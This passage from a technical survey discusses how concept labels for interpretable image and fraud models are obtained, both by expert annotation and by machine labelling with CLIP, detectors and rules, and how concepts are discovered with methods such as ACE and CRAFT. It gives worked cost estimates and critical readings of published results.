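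This makes agreement between experts a useful benchmark for a model. The system's choices overlapped with the clinicians' by 0.27 on average, which Chanda and colleagues describe as strong alignment. This overlap shows that the system differed from a clinician about as much as another clinician would, but not that either identified the signs correctly. As with the bird labels, a model that matches the labels much better than a second expert does may have inferred the concepts from the class or learned one annotator's habits.

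### Recording doubt

A yes-or-no label hides the difference between an obvious sign and a doubtful one. Some datasets keep this information. CUB includes its workers' certainty ratings, and CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has a separate label for uncertain findings. If several people label each image, the share who saw the sign can serve the same purpose. When two of four dermatologists see streaks, the label *q* is 0.5, and the usual training loss for a predicted probability *p*,

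−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

is lowest at *p* = 0.5. Training then pushes the prediction towards 0.5, whereas a union would push it towards 1. But 0.5 could also describe a sign that all four found doubtful. Keeping each person's answer, along with a certainty rating, preserves the distinction.

Many developers discard such detail before training. The radiologists who labelled LIDC-IDRI scored each lung nodule on graded scales for characteristics such as spiculation (spikes radiating from its edge). Ma and Gilhuijs took the median score and counted spiculation as present from 3 upwards. Scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 would therefore give the same label as four scores of 5, while scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 (median 2.5) would give "absent". They also removed nodules with a median malignancy score of 3, the middle of the scale, although radiologists would probably most want advice on these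 cases.

### What the work costs

An illustrative calculation shows the scale of the task. Two annotators who check 10,000 images for 20 concepts, at 3 seconds per concept, need

10,000 × 20 × 2 × 3 seconds = 1,200,000 seconds, or about 333 hours.

That is more than eight working weeks of 40 hours. If the first two experts disagree on a tenth of the 200,000 entries and a third expert spends 10 seconds on each dispute, this adds about 56 hours. Drawing masks takes longer. One annotator who draws three masks on each of 10,000 images, at 60 seconds per mask, needs 500 hours, not including any time to check the work.

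The result depends heavily on the time per answer. In a robotics experiment, *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* found that an expert user could answer 100 labelling questions in two minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, but these concerned simple concepts such as whether something was near. Dermoscopy is slower. Based on the pilot, Chanda and colleagues told their clinicians to allow up to 30 minutes to diagnose 15 lesions, choose criteria, mark regions and rate their confidence for each. At two minutes per image, labelling the 3,611 images once would take about 120 hours.

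Labelling can be faster if the labeller only ticks the terms that apply. SkinCon's labeller did this, ticking about three terms per image instead of answering 48 separate questions. However, an unticked term may have been overlooked.

### Labelling only some of the images

The simplest way to reduce the work is to avoid labelling near-duplicates. The 3,611 dermoscopic images show only 1,981 lesions, so annotating one image per lesion would have cut the work by 45 percent. The labels may not exactly fit other images of the same lesion if the angle or framing differs.

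A developer can also label concepts for only a sample of patients and train the model on all patients. Ma and Gilhuijs did this with concept bottleneck models for mammograms and lung scans. For patients without concept labels, they used the frequency of each sign among benign and malignant cases. If 60 percent of malignant masses are spiculated, training pushes the average prediction for the unlabelled malignant masses in each batch towards 0.6. The model still has to learn from the labelled images and the diagnoses which individual masses are spiculated.

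They also gave the label predictor a sensible starting point. The initial weight of each concept is

*w* = logit *P*(malignant | present) − logit *P*(malignant | absent)

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 80 percent of spiculated masses are malignant and 30 percent of the others are, the weight starts at 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23. With random initial weights, the model might begin by treating spiculation as evidence against cancer, and with few concept labels little would correct this.

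With concept labels for 10 percent of patients, the method's average concept AUC for breast masses was 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The method also did better on calcifications (0.787 against 0.650) and lung nodules (0.642 against 0.597). But these figures overstate how much the method reduces labelling, because the frequencies came from the concept labels of all the training patients. Ma and Gilhuijs therefore also tried frequencies based on general radiological knowledge. The table gives the average concept AUC with labels for 0 to 20 percent of patients.

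| | Standard model | Frequencies from general knowledge | Frequencies from the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

Most of the gain remained, so the method can help a hospital that has few labels of its own. But the concept predictions were still weak. A model with an AUC of 0.68 ranks an image with the sign above one without it only about two times in three. Results for rare signs may also be worse than the average, but Ma and Gilhuijs did not examine them separately.

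### Choosing which labels to request

A team can label the examples from which the model is likely to learn most, instead of a random sample. This is called active learning. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes it as a loop in which software uses the current model to select examples, a person labels them, and the software then uses the updated model to select more.

Debole and colleagues select individual image-concept pairs for labelling. CelebA has 39 concepts per face, so a random method that draws 60 images in each round and labels every concept needs 2,340 labels. Their method draws 95 images, which gives 3,705 pairs, and selects the 2,340 with the least certain predictions. It measures uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Both methods use the same number of labels, but theirs may take longer because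 the annotator has to look at 95 images instead of 60.

Developers can also choose which concepts to label by expected information gain, which is how much a label should reduce the uncertainty about the model's final output. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) considers both this and uncertainty about the concept, for models that score outputs according to human preferences. If a melanoma model can't tell whether a lesion has streaks but would diagnose melanoma either way, a developer would request the label based on uncertainty about the concept, but not based on expected information gain. The label may still be worth having if the developer wants correct explanations as well as correct diagnoses.

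Active selection should help most with rare signs. In the robotics experiment, *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) found that random questions worked well when positive examples were common, and that active selection helped more the harder they were to find. A mixture of random questions and questions about borderline cases seemed to work best overall. A mixture is plausibly best for dermoscopy too, since a model that has seen hardly any streaks can't reliably judge which images are borderline.

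People can also select some of the images themselves. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that letting users pick from a carefully arranged set of images was more efficient than having software present them one at a time. A dermatologist could scan a page of thumbnails for blue-whitish veils much faster than she could answer a question about each one.

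Actively selected labels over-represent difficult cases, so they are unsuitable for measuring how common a sign is or how accurate the finished model is. The team needs a separate random sample for those measurements.

Where masks are necessary, combining them with cheaper labels can help. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) cites evidence that, on a limited budget, spending part of the money on image-level labels produces better segmentation models than spending it all on masks. The best split depends on the data and isn't known in advance.

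### Crowd workers and highlighted regions

Concepts that anyone can recognise don't need an expert to label them. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) had online workers describe only the parts of an image that a trained network relied on. Their system highlights these parts with a heat map. Workers draw boxes around the things they recognise there and give each one a name and attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Software then corrects the spelling, groups similar words and builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept.

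A statistical test identifies the concepts associated with a particular output. Cramér's *V* measures the strength of the association, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. If workers find a flashing light in 70 of 100 images that the network classifies as ambulances and in 10 of 100 that it classifies as vans, *V* is 0.61. A high value does not prove that the network uses the light, because the highlighted area may include things that merely appear next to what the network uses.

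To find out how many images the method needs, Balayn and colleagues annotated images themselves and compared the results from smaller samples with those from 400. For concepts with *V* above 0.4, 100 images were enough. They recovered at least 90 percent of the concepts with *V* above 0.2 from 200 images, and nearly all of them from 300. The 400-image reference came from the same method, so the comparison shows that the results become stable but not that they are correct. The tasks also had only two or three classes.

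The crowd's work was affordable but slow. Each batch of ten images went to three workers, who took 28 minutes each on average, which adds up to 42 hours of paid work for 300 images.

On a task with sharks, lobsters and a freshwater fish called the tench, the workers found the main biases the researchers expected. The network associated water with sharks, grass and trees with tench, and plates with lobsters. But measured against Balayn and colleagues' own annotations, the workers' concepts had a precision of only 0.48 and a recall of 0.61. The researchers attribute this mostly to differences in vocabulary. For example, workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish", and these counted as different concepts. The examples support this explanation, but the figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from real mistakes.

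A fixed vocabulary would make the answers easier to compare, but a list of fish parts would not have included plates. Free descriptions are therefore better for discovering what a network relies on. They are less suitable for dermoscopy, where an untrained worker could describe a ruler but would probably not recognise polymorphous vessels. The labels are also hard to reuse for another network or for training a concept bottleneck model, because workers described only what the first network's heat maps highlighted and left signs elsewhere in the image unlabelled.

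## Labelling an existing dataset by machine

Software can label in hours a dataset that would take experts weeks, using either records that an organisation already keeps or models that link images to text. Before using these labels, a team needs to know how closely they match an expert's. Most studies report this as AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Rules and past decisions

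Payment companies often run hand-written fraud rules alongside a machine-learning model, and they store which rules each payment triggered. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) turned these records into concept labels for an online retailer. With the help of fraud analysts, the researchers drew up a list of concepts and linked the existing rules to it, which gave 300 associations. One rule, for example, is triggered when a user has tried several different cards in the past week. It is linked to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", so every payment that triggers it receives both labels. The researchers labelled 9.3 million payments this way.

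They then trained a network that first predicts the concepts and then uses them to predict the fraud decision. Three analysts labelled 1,561 payments by hand to provide data for testing it. The table shows the AUC for some of the concepts. The last column gives the AUC after the network had also been trained on 1,000 of the hand-labelled payments.

| Concept | Tested on rule labels | Tested on analysts' labels | Same, after learning from analysts |
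|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Mean of all 12 concepts | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The network had learned to predict the rules well, but the rules did not match what the analysts meant by the concepts. For "suspicious items", an AUC of 0.29 means the network tended to rank payments in the opposite order to the analysts. Balayan and colleagues conclude that the network can generalise from rule labels, but a mean of 0.54 hardly supports this. Some of the mismatch may be due to the analysts, whose accuracy in a small preliminary test was only 60 to 64 percent.

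Rule labels are particularly poor at recording normal behaviour. The rules exist to catch anomalies, so few of them correspond to "nothing suspicious" or "all details match". Even among the suspicious concepts, "suspicious delivery" had only five rules, and all of them fired rarely. If no rule for a concept fires, the payment is labelled "absent" for that concept, although nobody has checked it.

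Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) combined rule labels with analysts' labels in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*. Their baseline network learned from 842 payments that analysts had labelled. Another network learned first from 4.8 million payments with rule labels, then from the analysts' labels. At the same false-alarm rate, its fraud recall was 417.8 percent higher than the baseline's, and its concept predictions were 9.26 percent better.

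The gain in fraud detection is weak evidence for the value of the rule labels, because the larger dataset also contained 4.8 million accurate records of which payments were fraudulent, while the baseline had only 842. A fairer baseline would have been trained to detect fraud on all the payments and to predict concepts on the 842. The smaller gain is more informative, but it appeared only after the second stage. With rule labels alone, the networks predicted the concepts worse than the better baseline networks did.

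#### Rules as evidence

A rule can also serve as evidence for a concept without determining the label. For *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), analysts labelled 2,643 payments for six concepts. The researchers used 1,934 of these to train random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. The forests learned from the analysts' labels how much weight to give the details of each payment, the rules it had triggered and any manual decision about it. They then estimated the probability of each concept for about 500,000 payments that were hardest for the existing fraud system to classify.

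The forests had a mean AUC of 0.757 on 506 payments set aside for testing. A neural network trained on the forests' labels reached 0.781, even though it used only the information available when the payment arrived. Bento and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of training examples, but the test set has only about 57 cases of high-speed ordering, so chance may account for part of the difference. Bento and colleagues also claim to have reduced the labelling work by more than three orders of magnitude, but 500,000 divided by 2,643 is about 190, which is just over two orders of magnitude.

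These results are much better than the 0.54 from direct mapping. The concepts and test payments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company with both rules and analysts should use the rules as inputs and the analysts' answers as labels.

Bento and colleagues used the labels to explain fraud models that have no concepts of their own. Their explainer approximates such a model's fraud score as

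ŷ = Σᵢ αᵢ ĉᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept *i* and αᵢ is its weight for that payment. With the retailer's most accurate model, the best version was off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which creates a problem for concepts that count against fraud. "Good customer history" can only add to the fraud score in this formula, so an analyst could see a reassuring sign listed as a reason for suspicion.

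### Findings from radiology reports

Radiologists describe what they see in a written report, and software can extract concepts from it. The labels in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, come from such a program. It searches each report for phrases that name a finding and classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Suppose a report reads "No pneumothorax. Possible small pleural effusion." The program records pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as absent and effusion (fluid around the lung) as uncertain, and it leaves the entry for fractures blank because the report doesn't mention them.

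A developer who needs yes-or-no labels has to decide how to handle uncertain and blank entries. *Federated Concept-Based Models*, which uses 13 CheXpert findings as concepts, counts uncertain findings as present and blank ones as absent. In the example, the possible effusion would get the same label as an obvious one, and the fracture would be labelled absent. But a radiologist might not mention an old, healed rib fracture because it is irrelevant to the reason for the X-ray. Since wrong concept labels do more harm than missing ones, leaving blank entries out of training would be safer.

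The paper's appendix describes these labels as "expert-labeled", but according to the main text they were extracted from reports. An expert wrote each report, but nobody checked each image against the list of 13 findings. Reports can also mention things that the image doesn't show, because the radiologist may know the patient's history or have seen earlier scans.

Testing a model on such labels can hide errors that affect both the concepts and the class. In the same experiment, the model had to predict whether an X-ray showed anything abnormal, and this label also came from CheXpert. If the program missed the only finding in a report, the concept and class labels could both be wrong, and a model that reproduced both errors would be marked correct.

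### Comparing an image with a phrase

Many datasets have neither rules nor reports. For these, developers can use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. CLIP turns an image *x* into a vector *V*(*x*) and a phrase *c* into a vector *T*(*c*). The cosine similarity between them is

sim(*x*, *c*) = *V*(*x*) · *T*(*c*) / (‖*V*(*x*)‖ ‖*T*(*c*)‖)

and it should be higher for "a lesion with streaks" if the image shows streaks.

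Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, made machine labelling a common way to build concept bottleneck models without human concept labels. A language model generates a list of concept phrases. CLIP scores every training image against every phrase, and a separate network learns to reproduce the scores. A linear layer then predicts the class from that network's outputs. LaBo, another method from 2023, skips the separate network and passes CLIP's scores directly to the final layer.

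#### Where to cut

Turning similarity scores into labels requires a separate threshold for each concept, because a score of 0.25 might be high for one phrase and low for another. *Federated Concept-Based Models* sets these thresholds automatically for a chest X-ray dataset without concept labels. It scores the images with CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, and divides each concept's scores into two groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with two provisional centres and assigns each score to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For the scores 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32, the final centres are 0.20 and 0.31. Scores above the midpoint, 0.255, count as "present".

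The procedure works well if the scores form two separate groups of similar size. But it always produces two groups, even if every image shows the concept or none does, and it can fail badly for rare signs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 lesions have streaks, the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and lesions with streaks score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. The scores are then useful, with an AUC of about 0.86, but k-means would place the cut near the middle of the much larger group without streaks. It would label about 480 lesions "present", and only 37 of them would have streaks.

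With a few dozen expert labels, a developer could choose a better threshold or find out that none works. Diagnostic accuracy can't replace this check. A bottleneck model trained on the automatic chest X-ray labels detected pneumothorax with 73.9 percent accuracy, compared with 74.1 percent for an ordinary network. Because of leakage, a model can reach this accuracy even if its concept scores have little to do with the concepts they are named after.

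#### Models trained on medical images

General models are trained on few medical images with captions that name clinical signs. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, compared CLIP with four medical models on dermoscopic images. They applied a threshold to each model's similarity scores to get a list of signs, then asked a language model for a diagnosis based on the list.

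With CLIP and with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on images from biomedical articles, the system called most lesions nevi and so often missed melanomas. It did much better with MONET and ExpLICD, two models trained on skin images. With ExpLICD, its balanced accuracy was 8 percent higher than that of a standard concept bottleneck model on PH2, 5 percent higher on HAM10000 and 1.5 percent higher on derm7pt. A third dermatology model did worse than these two. Patrício and colleagues suggest that this was because only its final layers had been adapted to skin images, with the rest of CLIP left unchanged.

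These results are about diagnoses, so they don't show how often the listed signs were correct. But when the researchers replaced MONET's concept predictions with the human labels, the diagnoses improved considerably on all three datasets, so many of the predictions must have been wrong. Using GPT-4 for the diagnosis instead of smaller language models made little difference.

The system also did better on PH2 and derm7pt when it received a few similar cases as examples. It is unclear how much human labelling this takes. According to the paper's description of the method, the examples include human concept labels, but according to its discussion, the concepts come from the vision-language model.

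### Asking a question for each concept

Newer multimodal models can answer questions about an image, so a developer can ask "Does this lesion have streaks?" and record the answer. CBVLM does this for medical images. This approach needs no threshold, and the question can include the clinical definition or allow the answer "cannot tell". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) uses a multimodal model to label only a selected subset of the images, for concepts found inside an existing network.

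The cost depends on how many questions the developer asks. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) puts the price of the largest language models at over $20 per million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Labelling 10,000 images for 20 concepts, one concept at a time, takes 200,000 questions. If each question uses 1,000 tokens, including the image, the total is about $4,000. Asking about all 20 concepts at once would cost far less because the model would process each image only once, but the answers might influence one another.

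Yu and Zhao work with text, such as restaurant reviews. A language model proposes yes-or-no concepts and labels a first sample, and they then drop the concepts whose labels look random. Their test is

*H*(*c*) / log 2 > η

where *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the concept's labels and η is a threshold. The ratio is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. They describe this as a way to remove concepts that the model cannot label consistently.

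If the entropy is calculated across different texts, however, it measures how common a concept is. Suppose half of the reviews complain about waiting times and the model labels every review correctly. The ratio is 1, so the test rejects the concept. A model that answered "yes" for every review would pass. To test consistency, a developer can reword the questions, ask the model again, and calculate Cohen's kappa for the two sets of answers. A model could still consistently mistake hairs for streaks, which only a comparison with expert labels would reveal.

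### Boxes and masks from a text prompt

A text-prompted detector takes an image and a phrase and returns boxes around the matching regions, each with a confidence score. VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model from 2024, gets its concept labels from one such detector, Grounding DINO. If the detector finds a "red wing" with enough confidence, the image gets the label "red wing: present" and a box that shows where the wing is. The box lets a user check the label faster than they could check a similarity score alone.

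Boxes suit compact objects better than they suit many clinical signs. A straight streak 100 pixels long and 5 pixels wide, running diagonally across a lesion, would fill only 9 percent of the smallest upright box around it, which measures about 74 by 74 pixels. Even a perfect box would therefore have an IoU of 0.09 with the streak's mask. A pigment network can spread over most of the lesion, so a box around it would add little information to a box around the lesion.

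Segmentation models return masks instead. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box but does not name it. SAM 2 extended this to video in 2024. SAM 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object.

Developers can pass the boxes from a detector to a segmentation model to get masks, but if the detector has mistaken a hair for a streak, the segmentation model will outline the hair precisely and the mask will be labelled as a streak. In dermoscopy, it may work better for a dermatologist to click on each sign and name it, and for the software to trace its outline. She would still have to correct the outline where a sign has no clear edge, such as a blue-whitish veil that fades into the surrounding skin.

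### Everyday objects and medical images

In *Concepts Worth Having* (May 2026), Debole and colleagues measured how well bottleneck models with machine-made labels predict concepts that people have labelled. The table gives the mean AUC. "Shapes" are computer-generated scenes with coloured objects. The last row shows a standard concept bottleneck model trained on all the human labels.

| Model and source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
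|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo (CLIP similarity) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP similarity) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

For birds, VLG-CBM came close to the model with human labels, but for skin lesions its predictions were no better than guessing. The bird result may overstate how well it detects attributes, because the 112 concepts appear to be the ones that Koh and colleagues labelled by species, and a model can score well on those by recognising the species without detecting the attribute. The low scores for shapes are more surprising, since colours and simple objects should be easy, but a scene contains several coloured surfaces and a phrase such as "red" doesn't specify which one should be red.

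The seven "concepts" in the skin data are types of lesion, such as melanoma, rather than clinical signs, and the model's task is to decide whether the lesion is malignant. An explanation of the form "malignant, because it is a melanoma" would not help a dermatologist much. The low scores show that these general models recognise skin diseases poorly, but it is unclear how well they detect signs such as streaks or irregular vessels.

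CLIP dates from 2021 and Grounding DINO from 2024, so the figures do not apply to the multimodal models released since. Hospitals that want to use a newer model would have to test it on their own concepts.

### Spreading a few expert labels

Debole and colleagues propose a compromise called VH-CBM, in which experts label a small number of images and software extends these labels to the rest. The software uses the vectors that a model such as CLIP computes for images, but not CLIP's own predictions of whether a phrase fits an image. The method assumes that similar images have similar vectors, even where those predictions are wrong.

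The extension relies on Gaussian processes, one or more for each concept, which predict a value for each image, with a margin of error, from labelled images nearby. As in concept activation regions, a kernel determines how strongly one image *z* influences another image *z*′:

*K*(*z*, *z*′) = α² exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2ρ²)

The length ρ sets how far the influence reaches, and both α and ρ are fitted to the data.

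As a simplified example, suppose that only one image is labelled, its label "streaks" has the value 1, α is 1, and *s* = 0.1 allows for noise in the labels. If the kernel value between this image and a new one is *k*, the prediction for the new image is *k*/(1 + *s*) and its variance is 1 − *k*²/(1 + *s*). At a distance of ρ, *k* is 0.61, so the prediction is 0.55 with a variance of 0.67. At a distance of 3ρ, *k* is only 0.01. The prediction is then close to 0 and the variance close to 1, so the labelled image provides almost no information about the new one.

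When hundreds of images are labelled, the process combines the influence of all of them. For concepts with several mutually exclusive values, such as colour, VH-CBM uses one process per value and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from the concept scores, using the whole training set because every image has a class label.

#### Results with 340 labelled images

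The experiments began with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. VH-CBM selected concepts for labelling according to their uncertainty, while the other methods received complete labels for random images. The total is 0.71 percent of the training images for shapes, 1.4 percent for faces, 4.8 percent for skin lesions and 7.0 percent for birds. The table again shows the mean AUC for the concepts.

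| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model, 340 images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 images | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Standard bottleneck model, all labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

On shapes and faces, with about 1 percent of the data labelled, VH-CBM predicted the concepts far better than any of the models with only machine-made labels. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated than those of the other bottleneck models, so a user could rely more on the difference between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.9. On birds, it identified the species better than the standard model trained on all the labels.

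Much of the benefit comes from having some human labels. On shapes, faces and skin lesions, the standard bottleneck model trained on 340 images also beat all three models with machine-made labels. The Gaussian processes added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its AUC on faces. Debole and colleagues also tried a linear classifier on the image vectors, much like the one behind a concept activation vector. With DINOv3, it matched or beat VH-CBM on faces and skin lesions. A team could therefore start with the linear classifier and see whether VH-CBM improves on it.

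The language part of the vision-language model seems to matter little here. DINOv3 (a different model from Grounding DINO) learned from images alone and mostly did better than CLIP. This could help specialties where captions are scarce, as long as images that share a sign have similar vectors. The skin experiment does not show whether they do, because the type of lesion affects the whole image, while a few streaks may barely change the vector.

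Labelling even a small percentage of a dataset can be a lot of work. Fully labelling 340 bird photographs takes 38,080 entries, or about 32 hours at 3 seconds each. With the 18 dermoscopic signs used by Chanda and colleagues, 340 lesions would need 6,120 entries, or about 5 hours for one annotator. Rare signs remain a problem because a random sample of 340 images from the ISIC challenge data would contain only about 13 with streaks.

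### Accurate labels and usable concepts

Debole et al. (2026) tested several bottleneck models with machine-made labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They found that labels from vision-language models can differ noticeably from experts' labels, depending on the task, and that the accuracy of a model's concepts is not strongly correlated with other measures of their quality.

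One of these measures is disentanglement, which is high if each concept score carries information about its own concept and little about the others. In the VH-CBM experiments on birds, VH-CBM with CLIP was slightly more accurate than VLG-CBM (AUC 0.92 against 0.91) but had lower disentanglement (0.56 against 0.61). On skin lesions, the model with all the human labels had an AUC of 0.91 but a disentanglement of only 0.28. When disentanglement is low, correcting one concept can distort the evidence for another, as it can with leakage, and checking the labels one concept at a time would not reveal this.

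Accuracy on the final task is even less informative about the concepts. On the face photographs, where the task was to predict a person's sex, Label-free CBM had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.99, versus 0.96 for the model trained on all the human labels. But its concept AUC was 0.68, versus 0.93 for the other model, so a developer who compared only the final predictions would choose the model with the worse explanations.

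### Choosing a source of labels

The table compares the sources whose concept predictions a study measured against human labels. The datasets differ, so the figures do not strictly rank the sources.

| Source | Main cost | Mean concept AUC | Use of expert-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules mapped to concepts | Reviewing a few hundred associations | 0.54 | To find rules that don't match their concept |
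| Random forests with rules as inputs | Labelling 2,643 payments | 0.76 | For training and testing |
| Similarity to a phrase | A few hours of computing | 0.45 to 0.72 | To set thresholds and drop weak concepts |
| Text-prompted detector | A few hours of computing | 0.50 to 0.91 | To find concepts it cannot detect |
| VH-CBM | Labelling 340 images | 0.82 to 0.96 | For training and testing |

Extracting labels from reports is cheap where reports exist, but experts should check a sample of the labels against the images, particularly for findings that the reports don't mention. The main cost of questioning a multimodal model is the fee, and accuracy has to be measured for each model and concept.

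Computing time is rarely a problem. Patrício and colleagues' system took less than 3 seconds per image on one graphics processor, including the diagnosis, so 10,000 images would take at most about 8 hours. Expert time is the greater constraint, and every source of labels requires some. If experts confirm 80 of 100 randomly chosen "present" labels for a concept, the true share of correct labels is probably between 71 and 87 percent. Checking 20 concepts this way takes 2,000 answers, and experts must also check a sample of "absent" labels to find concepts the software missed.

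A hospital that has to collect several hundred expert labels for testing could label a few hundred more images and use those for training, as VH-CBM does. The two sets must stay separate, and the experts should not see the machine's answers while they label. Based on the available results, the extra training labels seem worth collecting for clinical signs, but they may not be worth the effort for everyday objects that a detector finds reliably.

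## Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

Before a team can label a dataset, it has to decide which concepts to label. Alternatively, software can search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which someone then names.

The best argument for discovering concepts first is that a network may rely on something no expert thought to list. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues searched for patterns in images of the class "tailed frog" and found that one was human hands, presumably because people hold the frog while someone takes the picture. A zoologist asked to list a frog's features would probably not have mentioned hands.

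Lists can also contain concepts that are useless for the task. De Santis found that lists of skin lesion concepts written by language models included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", neither of which a network can learn from a photograph of a lesion. And a network may have learned something experts don't yet know. De Santis cites researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

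### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE) in 2019. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, describe three steps:

1. Software cuts the images of a class into regions of similar pixels, at three levels of detail. Sauter and colleagues used 15, 50 and 80 regions per image.
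2. It runs each piece through the network, with grey filling the rest of the frame, and groups pieces that produce similar activations. Up to 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group represent the concept.
3. It fits a concept activation vector to each group and computes its TCAV score. A significance test removes groups that do no better than random pieces.

The groups replace labelled probe images. The analyst receives a set of similar-looking pieces and a score, and has to work out what the pieces have in common.

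### Planted faults in tissue slides

Sauter and colleagues tested ACE on networks that detect or classify skin cancer in microscope images of stained tissue. They deliberately introduced faults into the training data, so they knew what ACE should reveal.

| Fault in the training data | Result from ACE |
|---|---|
| A red square in the corner of every tumour image | A group of red squares, linked to cancer |
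| Melanomas from one collection and other tumours from another, with different stains and scanners | One significant group, with every piece from the melanoma collection |
| No slides showing the reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin | Five groups linked to healthy tissue and one to cancer, compared with one and four without the fault |
| Tumour images half as likely to appear in training | Four groups linked to healthy tissue and one to cancer, whereas without the fault all were linked to cancer |

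Test accuracy did not reveal the first two faults, since both networks scored 100 percent. The AUC was 1.0 with or without the third fault.

The red squares were easy to recognise. The difference between the two collections was harder to see, and the researchers confirmed it by listing where each piece came from. The last two faults produced such similar charts that ACE could not show which was present. The researchers did not test ACE on a fault that depended on position, because ACE displays pieces without their location. They consider heat maps better suited to such faults.

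ACE also revealed a possible problem that nobody had planted, in a network that distinguished melanoma from other skin cancers with a balanced accuracy of 94.3 percent. The network's two significant groups showed similar cell nuclei in different surroundings, so it seemed to rely on the surrounding tissue. The nuclei resembled those of immune cells, which can gather around both kinds of tumour. But the pieces were too small for a diagnosis, and the researchers did not reach a final judgement.

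The researchers, some of whom worked in a hospital's dermatology department, judged the explanations themselves rather than asking independent pathologists to rate them. They had expected concepts to be more intuitive than heat maps, as earlier work on everyday photographs suggested, but found some explanations unintuitive, especially the bar charts of scores. They also already knew which faults to look for. A pathologist who did not know about the two collections might have seen only a group of differently stained cells.

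Because of the grey filling, the networks treated the outline of a piece as a sign of cancer, which made the groups meaningless. Covering random parts of the training images with grey solved this, but a hospital can't do that for a network it has already trained.

### Crops and better outlines

*CRAFT* (2023) avoids the filling by using rectangular crops, which many networks have already seen in training. It collects the crops' activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices *U* and *W* that minimise

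‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative entries in *U* or *W*.

Each column of *W* is a concept, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Suppose a crop's activations are (2, 3, 1) and two of the concepts are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The crop then contains 2 units of the first concept and 1 unit of the second, whereas ACE would have to put the crop in a single group. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel one another out, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

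If a concept seems to mix several things, the method takes the 10 percent of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. This can split the concept into more specific ones.

To measure importance, *CRAFT* randomly varies the amounts of all the concepts and records the class score *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all concepts except *i*)] / Var(*Y*)

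This is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is fixed. Unlike a TCAV score, it reflects the size of the effect, but it doesn't show the direction. A high value for grey patterns could mean that they raise or lower the melanoma score.

A crop around a streak also includes the skin beside it. HU-MCD, the 2025 method that found the hands, uses irregular pieces again but gets their outlines from the Segment Anything Model. It also passes each outline through the network's layers, so the layers largely ignore everything outside it and the pieces need no grey filling.

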